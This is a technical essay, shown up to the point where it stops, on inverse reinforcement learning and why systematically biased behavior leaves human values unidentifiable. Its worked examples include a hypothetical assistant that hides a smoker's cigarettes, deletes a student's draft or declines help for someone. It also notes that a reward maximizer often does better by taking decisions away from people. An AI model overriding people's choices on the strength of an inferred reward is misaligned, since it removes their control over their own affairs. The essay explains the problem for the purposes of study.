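# What Value Learning Can Recover from Systematically Biased Behavior

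## What is inferred from behavior, and what has to be assumed

Value learning from behavior means inferring what people want from what they do. Economists do this when they study how workers choose between job offers, and engineers do it when they record good drivers to set an objective for a self-driving car. In machine learning, this is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Every version needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Most versions assume that people act almost rationally, with occasional random mistakes, but people depart from that assumption systematically.

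*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects the work to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student may not have cared much about the deadline, or may have cared a great deal and underestimated the work, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. Both explanations fit the same behavior, but they call for different responses from anyone who wants to help with the next paper. It would be kind to leave the student in peace if the deadline didn't matter to them, and to press for an earlier start if it did.

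### The decision problem

Researchers usually model a situation like the student's as a Markov decision process, in which a person acts step by step and the results depend partly on chance. It has a set of states s (how much time remains, how much of the draft exists), a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R(s,a) measures how much the person wants what happens at each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards by the same proportion for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two steps away.

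A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and so describes the behavior completely. Its value is the discounted sum of the rewards it earns on average:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The value of a single action, Q(s,a), is what the person gets by taking that action now and acting as well as possible ever after:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

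Here the sum is over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next actions. The regret of a policy π is max J − J(π), the difference in value between the best policy and π under the person's true reward function.

Suppose a free week is worth 1 to the student, a paper submitted on time is worth 10, and γ = 0.9. Starting this week gives a 90% chance of making the deadline, and starting next week gives a 30% chance. Starting now then has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and waiting has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, so waiting is a mistake with a regret of 4.4. But a student who wrongly believes the chance will still be 90% after a week off values waiting at 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, and so waits, even though nothing is wrong with their wants or the rest of their planning.

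### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a policy, or from a sample of choices, and looks for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL relies on a demonstrator model, an assumed rule f that turns the reward function R of the demonstrator (the person being observed) into a policy f(R). *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) writes the inference as one equation. The demonstrator actually acts by some rule g, so the observer sees g(R). The observer assumes f, and so infers a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). When f and g differ, the model is misspecified, and R′ need not resemble R. Leaving f open does not solve the problem, because every reward function fits the behavior under some rule.

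The oldest demonstrator model in IRL is optimality, which assumes that the person always takes an action with the highest Q. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced this model and noted that a large set of reward functions makes any given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because then no action beats any other. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb that favor rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Assuming optimality can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. An observer who sees the student wait, and who assumes that the student knows the true odds, has to conclude that the paper's worth r satisfies 1 + 0.27r ≥ 0.81r. This means r is at most about 1.85, when the paper's real worth is 10.

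Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), allowed for slips. In their model, which most later work calls noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational, better actions are likelier but no action is impossible:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

β expresses how much confidence the observer has in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the behavior approaches optimality. A student who knew the odds would wait about 10% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 1% of the time at β = 1. The observer multiplies such probabilities over all the observed choices, combines them with a prior over reward functions, and gets a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir justify the rule's exponential form on grounds of convenience rather than psychology, saying that it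 "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Using a single β for everything a person does is a further simplification. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human feedback, instead treats bias as varying from one response to the next.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which modeled the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, also pointed out that the action-by-action rule can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. At the first fork, the driver faces two roads of equal value and takes each half the time. The two routes that share a road then split its half, so the three routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. Ziebart and colleagues instead made the probability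 of each whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which gives each route a third. On trips held back for testing, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for a model that just picks the fastest road.

Road networks are predictable, and much of life isn't. For settings with chance in them, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, required that each choice depend only on what has already happened. In the discounted form now common, the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping behavior unpredictable:

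E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness, and α is the weight of the bonus. The solution is exponential again, with P(a|s) proportional to exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α), but it uses a softened value that gives credit for having several good options later on:

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s′,a′)/α)

At the taxi driver's fork, with α = 1 and no discounting, the road that leads to two equally good routes has a value log 2 higher than the road that leads to one. The driver therefore takes it two times in three, and ends up on each of the three routes a third of the time. This has some merit as a model of real people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveler who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes,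 because a single missed connection would cancel the time saved.

Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. Their model, dynamic discrete choice, builds on work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and John Rust in 1987. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it assumes people always choose optimally, but partly on grounds the observer cannot see, which enter the model as random shocks. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that with standard shocks (a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale) and α = 1, the two models predict exactly the same choices, so no record of behavior can tell them apart. Behavior therefore cannot show whether the shocks are real wants, in which case the rare choice that looks worse was right for that person at that moment, or lapses, in which case it was an error.

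All of these models require further assumptions. Researchers have to supply the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and they usually assume that the demonstrator plans with the same ones. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator isn't experimenting and doesn't change policy over time. All IRL depends on the assumption that a reward function can express what the person wants, which is false for some natural preferences.

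### Copying a person and acting for one

How much a wrong reward function matters depends on what the observer wants it for. It often matters little to someone who only wants to copy a skill. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the classic guarantee for this case. Its algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but it performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by that function. Suppose a taxi driver's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its average feature totals, so a copy that matches the driver's totals earns the same value whatever the weights are, and the observer doesn't need to learn them.

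The copy will not drive better than the taxi driver, though, because it learns the mistakes along with the skill, and it may drive much worse in another city. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this problem: a policy that worked where the expert demonstrated it can fail when the environment changes or new constraints apply. A reward function carries over because it can be used to plan again in the new setting. Economists want to know people's preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a lower one would do. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car owners wanted under the existing tax and then computed how they would behave under others. They found that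 a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on gasoline could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Google estimated route preferences on a far larger scale, using 110 million Google Maps trips and a model with 360 million parameters, and the recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

For these uses, the reward function has to be right at least about the choices that will come up. Suppose that a week later the student's chance of success is down to 30%, and a colleague offers help that would make submission certain. Accepting means giving up the equivalent of two free weeks, so it is worth 10 − 2 = 8, while declining is worth 3. An assistant that has estimated the paper's value to the student at 1.85 declines on the student's behalf, which leaves the student 5 worse off. Shah and colleagues give a sillier example of the same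 problem, in which an observer who attributes the student's late nights to a taste for immediate pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing until dawn, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Noise and bias

In the noisily rational model, noise produces larger errors less often, and the best action is always the most frequent. Given enough observations, the frequencies therefore rank the actions in their true order. A systematic bias repeatedly departs from the best action in a predictable direction, so more data does not average it out. The student who believes in the 90% waits every term and loses 4.4 each time, but no positive β can make an action that loses value the most frequent choice. An observer who assumes the errors are noise can explain the waiting only by inferring that the paper is worth less than 1.85, and each further term makes the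 observer more certain of this.

Four biases cause most of the problems in this research. Myopia means planning only a few steps ahead. A myopic shopper, for example, buys the cheapest printer without considering the price of ink. The shopper may care about next year's money as much as anyone but doesn't plan that far ahead.

In inconsistent discounting, the person does look ahead but later changes their mind. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, people typically choose to wait the extra day, but when the 30 days are up, some of them take the $100. A constant γ rules this out because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kD after a delay of D days, allows it. With k = 0.2, the discounted value of the $110 is higher than that of the $100 when the choice is 30 days away (15.3 against 14.3), but lower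 on day 30 (91.7 against 100). Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a large body of behavioral research favors hyperbolic discounting as a description of people, while most IRL assumes a constant γ.

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. For example, someone might turn down a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails, even though it gains $25 on average. If losses count double for them, the toss is worth −$25 and refusing it makes sense. The refusal could be a mistake, but some people really do hate losing that much. Behavior alone cannot show which is true, so any answer depends on a normative assumption about what counts as an error or as a plausible want.

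False beliefs can make it harder to infer what people want from what they do. For example, a diner might walk across town to a restaurant that closed last week. The walk is good evidence that the diner wanted to eat there, but only to an observer who knows the diner thought it was open. An observer who assumes the diner knew about the closure has to explain the trip some other way, such as by a fondness for walking.

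### The order of the steps

An inference from behavior to wants then goes roughly like this.

1. The observer describes the situation (the states, the actions, the odds) and notes where the demonstrator may believe something else about it.
2. The observer chooses a demonstrator model. This is where the normative assumptions come in, because the model settles which departures from the best action count as errors.
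3. Under that model, the observer works out the feasible reward set, meaning all the reward functions that fit the behavior, and checks whether they disagree about anything the intended use depends on.
4. The observer compares the noisy model with biased rivals. If nobody knows the size or kind of the bias, the observer has to estimate it, for example from tasks where the demonstrator's goal is already known.
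5. The observer asks how far the inferred reward would move if the demonstrator model were somewhat wrong, and how much regret would follow from acting on it.
6. If the answer is too much, more of the same behavior will not help, and the observer needs evidence of another kind, such as what the demonstrator knew at the time.

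## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every inference from behavior needs a demonstrator model, and nobody has one that fits people well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without further assumptions, we cannot learn from someone's behavior both what they want (the reward function) and how they go wrong in pursuing it (the demonstrator model), however long we watch. They also argued that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not solve this problem, though it is enough for most other kinds of learning.

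### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the demonstrator model a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), so it contains all of the person's good sense and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Finding such a pair means decomposing the behavior into what the person wants and how they act on it.

Their setup is generous to the observer, who knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Nothing the person does could surprise this observer, so further watching has nothing to add. Even so, the observer faces the following theorem:

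For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

A planner that ignores its reward function and always returns the observed policy π is compatible with every reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule any of them out. Behavior also rules out few planners, because any planner that produces π from at least one reward function remains a candidate.

When the observer doesn't know the person's planner, watching the person in new environments doesn't help separate values from mistakes, since a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce whatever the person does there too. The ambiguity is less severe when the observer knows the planner. For example, if the person is known to be optimal, watching them in enough different environments can remove most of it.

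### Five accounts of one smoker

Suppose someone eats breakfast and then smokes a cigarette every morning, and, for simplicity, that neither choice affects anything later. The first three accounts in the table apply Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to this person. A friend of the smoker might give the fourth, and the fifth reverses the fourth.

| Account | Reward for eating, skipping | Reward for smoking, refraining | How the person chooses | What a helper would arrange |
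|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Breakfast and a cigarette |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Neither |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Eats and smokes whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Addicted | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the best action, except that they always smoke | Breakfast, no cigarette |
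| Flipped addicted | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the worst action, except that they always smoke | A cigarette, no breakfast |

All five accounts predict the same behavior every morning, indefinitely. If the addicted account is true, the best possible morning has breakfast and no cigarette, and is worth 2. A helper who believes the greedy account provides both, which is worth 1. A helper who believes the anti-greedy account provides neither, which is also worth 1 because that account is right about the cigarette but wrong about breakfast. A helper who believes the flipped account produces a morning worth 0, the worst possible outcome.

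The greedy account can still fit a smoker who buys nicotine patches and tells their friends every week that they want to quit. Buying and talking are also actions, so the account can be extended with a reward for owning patches and a reward for saying those words. An observer who takes the words as testimony is assuming that people mostly tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is sensible, but the observer can't derive it from the behavior alone.

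### How much a helper can lose

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyzed a similar problem, in which a robot's reward sensor may be faulty. The robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited the sensor. But if it bakes cakes instead, the cake readings could be the false ones and the shower reading the true one. Everitt and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how the sensor can go wrong, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to a person's behavior, which they treat as a corrupted signal of what the person wants.

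The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best plan is worth M, the worst is worth m and the helper's is worth V. The helper's regret is then M − V. Under −R every value changes sign, so the best plan is worth −m, the helper's is worth −V, and the regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Behavior is consistent with both R and −R, and applying the argument to the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound.

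For the addicted smoker, M is 2 and m is 0. A helper who decides about the breakfast and the cigarette by separate coin tosses gets V = 1 on average, so the helper's regret is 1 whether the addicted account or its flipped version is true.

The bound describes the worst case but not how likely it is. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the reading and the truth. In practice, a helper who settles on the wrong account and acts on it confidently is more worrying than one who hedges, because the confident helper can lose all of M − m.

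### Why simple explanations do not settle it

Most learning problems have a "no free lunch" theorem of this kind, but it usually causes little trouble. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but "add two" is the simplest rule, and most people would bet on 10. Simplicity might seem to favor the addicted account in the same way, since it explains the cigarettes, the patches and the complaints to friends with one desire and one weakness.

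To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any compatible pair yields the policy as soon as one applies p to R. No compatible pair can therefore have a program much shorter than the shortest program for π itself, which puts a floor under all of them. Three pairs sit almost on that floor, because a few extra lines of code turn a program for π into a program for each pair:

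- (p_π, 0), in which the planner returns π for every reward function and the reward is zero everywhere. This is the indifferent account.
- (p_g, R_π), in which R_π gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is the greedy account.
- (−p_g, −R_π), in which the reward changes sign and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. This is the anti-greedy account.

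Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. A fourth construction starts from any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior, including the correct one, and negates both parts. They define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) also fits the behavior, and writing it down takes only two more minus signs.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the program for the correct pair is a single "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the language to be c-reasonable, meaning that converting any compatible pair into any of these four alternatives lengthens the program by at most c bits. Ordinary languages should meet this condition with a small c, since finding the best action takes a short loop and flipping a sign takes one character. They prove that in any c-reasonable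 language, the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and (−p, −R) is within c bits of (p, R). The choice of c rests on intuition, because it is an old open question what makes a language reasonable in general.

These two propositions show that bad accounts always rank close to the top, but not which account ranks first. A small gap in length can still matter, because a simplicity prior normally halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If the addicted account were the shortest of all and its flipped version needed ten more bits, an observer would favor the addicted account by about a thousand to one, which is good enough for most purposes.

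The observer ends with the same odds they started with. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with physics, where a rival to general relativity could make exactly the same predictions. No data would ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but this wouldn't matter, because either could be used to make predictions. The five accounts of the smoker also make the same predictions, but the choice between them matters because the helper has to decide what to do about the cigarette.

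Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. The greedy pair looks slow, because a planner that compares every action has to run the whole policy once per action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length makes no difference to the indifferent pair. It also makes no difference to the other two pairs if the planner may read the reward function's source code. Limiting only the reward's complexity does not rule out a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not rule out the greedy planner. The nearest equivalent in practical machine learning is regularization, which penalizes a model for being complicated. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularization, though Shah thinks regularization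 would probably fail too.

### Is the sensible account more complicated?

Occam's razor misleads the observer only if the sensible account is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is, but they present this as a conjecture (number 9 in their paper) and argue for it informally. They call an account "sensible" or "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about who is being rational and when. They don't define this formally, because a good definition would probably solve the whole problem.

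They argue, in part, that real biases are intricate. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of these bids has to specify how much of each one was a mistake, for every product and every person. More generally, it has to contain enough information to calculate how much value a person loses in every situation. The degenerate accounts need almost no extra information for this, because the person never loses anything in the greedy and indifferent accounts and loses the same amount at every step in the anti-greedy account.

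People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If judging a choice to be a mistake depends on the judge's culture and on what the judge heard last, then that judgment requires information that isn't in the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for thousands of years for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behavior and have not found one.

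This reasoning has a gap. The sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest, because human behavior is itself very complicated. The question is whether some shorter program generates the same behavior without representing wants and biases. If brains contain something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behavior might compute those goals, and the sensible account would then be barely longer than that program. The long search for a simple rule is also weak evidence, since people searched for the laws of physics for just as long, and most scientists still trust simplicity as a guide in physics. The disagreement between judges is stronger evidence. It suggests that at least some of the basis for calling a behavior a mistake comes from outside the person being judged.

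*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) accepts the indifferent account, or something close to it. It describes people as completing patterns they have learned from their society, with rational calculation as one more learned script. Its proponents say Occam's razor favors it over theories of rational choice because it needs neither a built-in mechanism for maximizing reward nor a separate reward function for every context. They separately object to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from behavior, because it fails when tastes change, as when someone who prefers rock music later prefers electronic music. They may be right about prediction, but a theory without wants can't guide someone trying to help the smoker. Rawat and Rust describe the same trade-off in economics, where purely statistical models can summarize behavior without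 assuming rationality but can't show whether a new policy would leave people better off.

### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They identify "what is" with the behavior and "what ought to be" with the reward function. The missing premise is easiest to see in the formula for the probability of the behavior given a reward function:

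P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p)

Computing the sum over planners requires P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation, and the theorem shows that the behavior can't determine P(p).

*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the comparison to language models trained on human ratings. A person who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a moral conviction or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the options, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't distinguish these cases. The essay also argues that assuming a normative framework and fitting it to data only moves the gap to the choice of framework, since even assuming that values take the form of a utility function is a moral commitment. That seems right, but it is no objection to Armstrong and Mindermann, who openly ask for such assumptions and don't suggest that the data could justify them.

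The comparison with Hume is loose, though, because whether the smoker wants to quit may be an ordinary fact about the smoker's mind that behavior doesn't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of this kind in an appendix. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats almost anything Bob could have, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger one. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read Alice's thoughts could tell which one she has by seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

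An observer who can see an agent's decision process must still assume what its parts mean, and sometimes even a full description isn't enough to determine what the agent wants. Armstrong imagines an agent whose complete program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press another until somebody flips it back. The switch could override what the agent wants, like coercive brain surgery, in which case the agent wants the first button all along. It could free the agent from a tiresome obligation, in which case the agent wants the second button all along. Or it could change which button the agent enjoys, in which case the agent always wants the one it is pressing. People are far more complicated, which gives an observer more to look at, but they too can change what they pursue after an illness, an advertising campaign or a religious conversion. Their friends may disagree about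 whether the change freed them or damaged them.

### How people manage anyway

People often infer one another's wants correctly. Few observers would seriously consider that the smoker hates breakfast and eats it because they always act against their own wants. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018), Rohin Shah calls this ability one of the most perplexing parts of the result and suggests that people may have built-in expectations about how behavior relates to wants. A reader of the essay proposed that people simulate others on a very similar brain, and so do much worse with someone whose brain works unusually.

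Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can recognize each other's mistakes. They argue that the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree about each other's mistakes must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong adds that working out what someone wants in order to satisfy it is a different task from predicting their behavior, although the two feel the same to the person doing them. People's ability to recognize mistakes therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it makes the theorem less discouraging because it shows that usable assumptions exist. Those assumptions may still be hard to write down, just as recognizing faces is effortless for people but was very hard to program.

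Armstrong argues that a few obvious rules are not enough to single out the right account of someone's behavior. A commenter on his post pointed out that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against the anti-rational and indifferent accounts. Armstrong answered that any particular account is easy to rule out, but a vast number of others remain, and anyone who kept adding rules until only the right account was left would in effect be writing the reward function by hand.

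The smoker example shows what each side gets right. The rule "people usually choose what is good for them by their own lights" eliminates the anti-greedy, indifferent and flipped accounts, and it settles the question of breakfast. But the greedy and addicted accounts are both consistent with the rule, and they differ about the cigarette, the one thing a helper would want to know about. The rule works well where nobody had any doubt, but choosing between the two remaining accounts requires a more specific assumption about addiction.

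Practical systems always work with a restricted set of planners, and how much they can recover depends on the restriction. Everitt and colleagues get positive results for their robot once they assume that some states give true readings and that only a limited number of the others give false ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two assumptions about people who are still learning a task. It shows that if the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks toward zero over time, behavior reveals the learner's favorite action in each state and, in general, nothing else about their preferences. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, they can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the learner visited each state. But a perfectly noisily rational learner would already have to know the exact value of every action,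 which is an odd assumption about someone who is still learning.

Even a narrow set of planners can leave the direction of a preference open. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two answers from a language model without paying full attention. The standard method takes the log-odds of the choice (the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A) as the difference in reward between the answers. In Xing's model the log-odds are instead

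η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would see on careful reflection, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default lean toward one answer, for example because it has neater formatting. Suppose raters pick A 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.2. A may be slightly better, with Δ = 0.2, full attention (β = 1) and no lean. A may be much better in a way that raters rarely notice, with Δ = 2 and β = 0.1. Or B may be better, with Δ = −1, β = 0.1 and a lean of 0.3 toward A. Xing proves that passive comparisons cannot separate reward, attention and default, whatever the estimator and however many labels it gets. The model never allows β to be negative, so it excludes perverse raters from the start, and an observer still can't tell which answer is better without limiting the lean as well.

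Another response is to pursue a less ambitious goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for anyone who wants a complete reward function that a powerful system could safely maximize. Shah, who led the 2019 work on learning human biases, has become less optimistic about that project and doubts that it is necessary. He would rather build systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning as they act. This makes the problem smaller, because a navigation app doesn't need a theory of its users' addictions. But the problem remains for the decisions such a system does have to make. An assistant with a shopping list, for example, still has to decide whether to buy cigarettes.

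Making the system uncertain about the reward function does not help by itself. Shah points out that a system that has taken in all the available evidence and still has several candidate reward functions will maximize their average, which is itself a single reward function. If the smoker's assistant gives equal probability to the addicted account and its flipped version, the rewards cancel to zero and the assistant has no reason to do anything.

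### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about the reward function, the planner or both. They see "no reason for despair", because many options lie between assuming that people are noisily rational and assuming nothing except simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions would make it possible to learn the rest from data. Armstrong has since said that he wants to make inverse reinforcement learning work rather than discard it.

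An assumption of this kind can be modest, such as one Shah mentions, that regret is bad. If the smoker is miserable after every cigarette, an observer who treats misery afterward as a sign of a mistake will prefer the addicted account to the greedy one. The misery supports that account only because the assumption connects it to what the smoker wants. Algorithms that learn the planner also depend on an assumption, such as that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows the person's goals in some tasks.

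What counts as help depends on the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behavior leads to high regret. By that definition, a manipulative cigarette advertisement overrides the reward function of the addicted smoker, who would rather not smoke, but not that of the greedy smoker. They also note that a machine that maximizes what it takes to be an irrational person's reward function will often do better by taking decisions away from that person. If it mistakes a greedy smoker for an addicted one, it will hide the cigarettes of someone who simply enjoys them.

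Correctly separating a person's values from their mistakes can still leave a choice about which want to serve. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a person who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking hardly affects their health. They are neither addicted nor perverse, and really do want the cigarette. An assistant that knows all this must still decide whether to provide what the person wants now or what they would want if they knew the facts.

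## What stays ambiguous when the demonstrator model is right

An observer who knows exactly how a person turns wants into actions can discard most of the rival accounts in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because those accounts assume a different planner. Several reward functions will usually still fit the behavior, even with unlimited data. The number depends on the demonstrator model, and an optimal demonstrator leaves more candidates than one who makes random mistakes.

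### Optimal behavior gives only inequalities

Suppose the student with the paper to write knows the true odds and always chooses optimally. If the paper is worth r and a free week is worth w, starting now is worth 0.81r and waiting is worth w + 0.27r. The student starts now, which shows that 0.54r ≥ w. If w is 1, r could be any number from about 1.85 up. If w is also unknown, r and w could both be zero.

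The general case works the same way. Each action that the person could have taken and didn't gives one inequality, Q(s, chosen action) ≥ Q(s, other action). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write these inequalities in a form that goes back to Ng and Russell, for rewards that depend only on the state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

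P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the observed policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and R lists the reward of each state. The inequalities are linear in R, so the rewards that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides, which is the feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator. The set is unbounded because multiplying any reward in it by a positive number gives another reward in the set.

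The set always includes constant rewards and the kind of reward in the greedy account of the smoker. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how to construct every reward in the set. Each state s is assigned any number Ψ(s) as its value. Each optimal action gets a reward that makes its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state average exactly Ψ(s), and every other action gets any reward that makes this average lower than Ψ(s). The shortfall can be any size, so the behavior can't show whether the demonstrator mildly dislikes a rejected action or is horrified by it.

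This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help. When the student's chance was down to 30%, a colleague offered help that would mean giving up the equivalent of two free weeks. Accepting it makes sense only if 0.7r ≥ 2, or r is at least about 2.86. An optimal student's earlier decision to start on time shows only that r is at least 1.85, so it doesn't settle whether the student should accept.

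### Known errors show how strong a preference is

Now suppose that the student is noisily rational, with β = 1. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives

log P(a|s) − log P(b|s) = β (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))

The student starts on time 98.8% of the time and waits 1.2% of the time, a log ratio of 4.4. The observer therefore has an equation, 0.54r − w = 4.4, whereas the optimal student's behavior gave only an inequality. If a free week is worth w = 1, the paper is worth exactly r = 10. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because the student would then wait half the time.

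Choices with known random errors are thus more informative than perfect choices. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about people who compare two courses of action. A perfect judge always picks the better one, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100. A noisy judge with β = 1 picks it 52% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and practically always when it is 100, so an observer can infer the size of the difference, as well as its direction, from how often the judge picks each option.

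The extra information comes from the assumed form of the noise, though. If β were really 2, the same frequencies would mean 0.54r − w = 2.2, and the paper would be worth about 5.9. An observer who knows only that better actions are more likely can rank the actions but can't tell how much better one is than another. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise don't provide this extra information.

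The equation also needs a lot of data, because the evidence comes from rare mistakes. One late start in a hundred terms would give an estimate of about 10.4 for the paper's worth, and three would give 8.3. About 30% of hundred-term samples would have no late starts, and the estimate would be infinite.

### Potential shaping

The student's equation still has two unknowns, the paper and the free week. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show by counting that a gap like this is unavoidable. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain, one for each state. For a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus of weight α, they proved that the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state and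 find exactly one reward function that fits:

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

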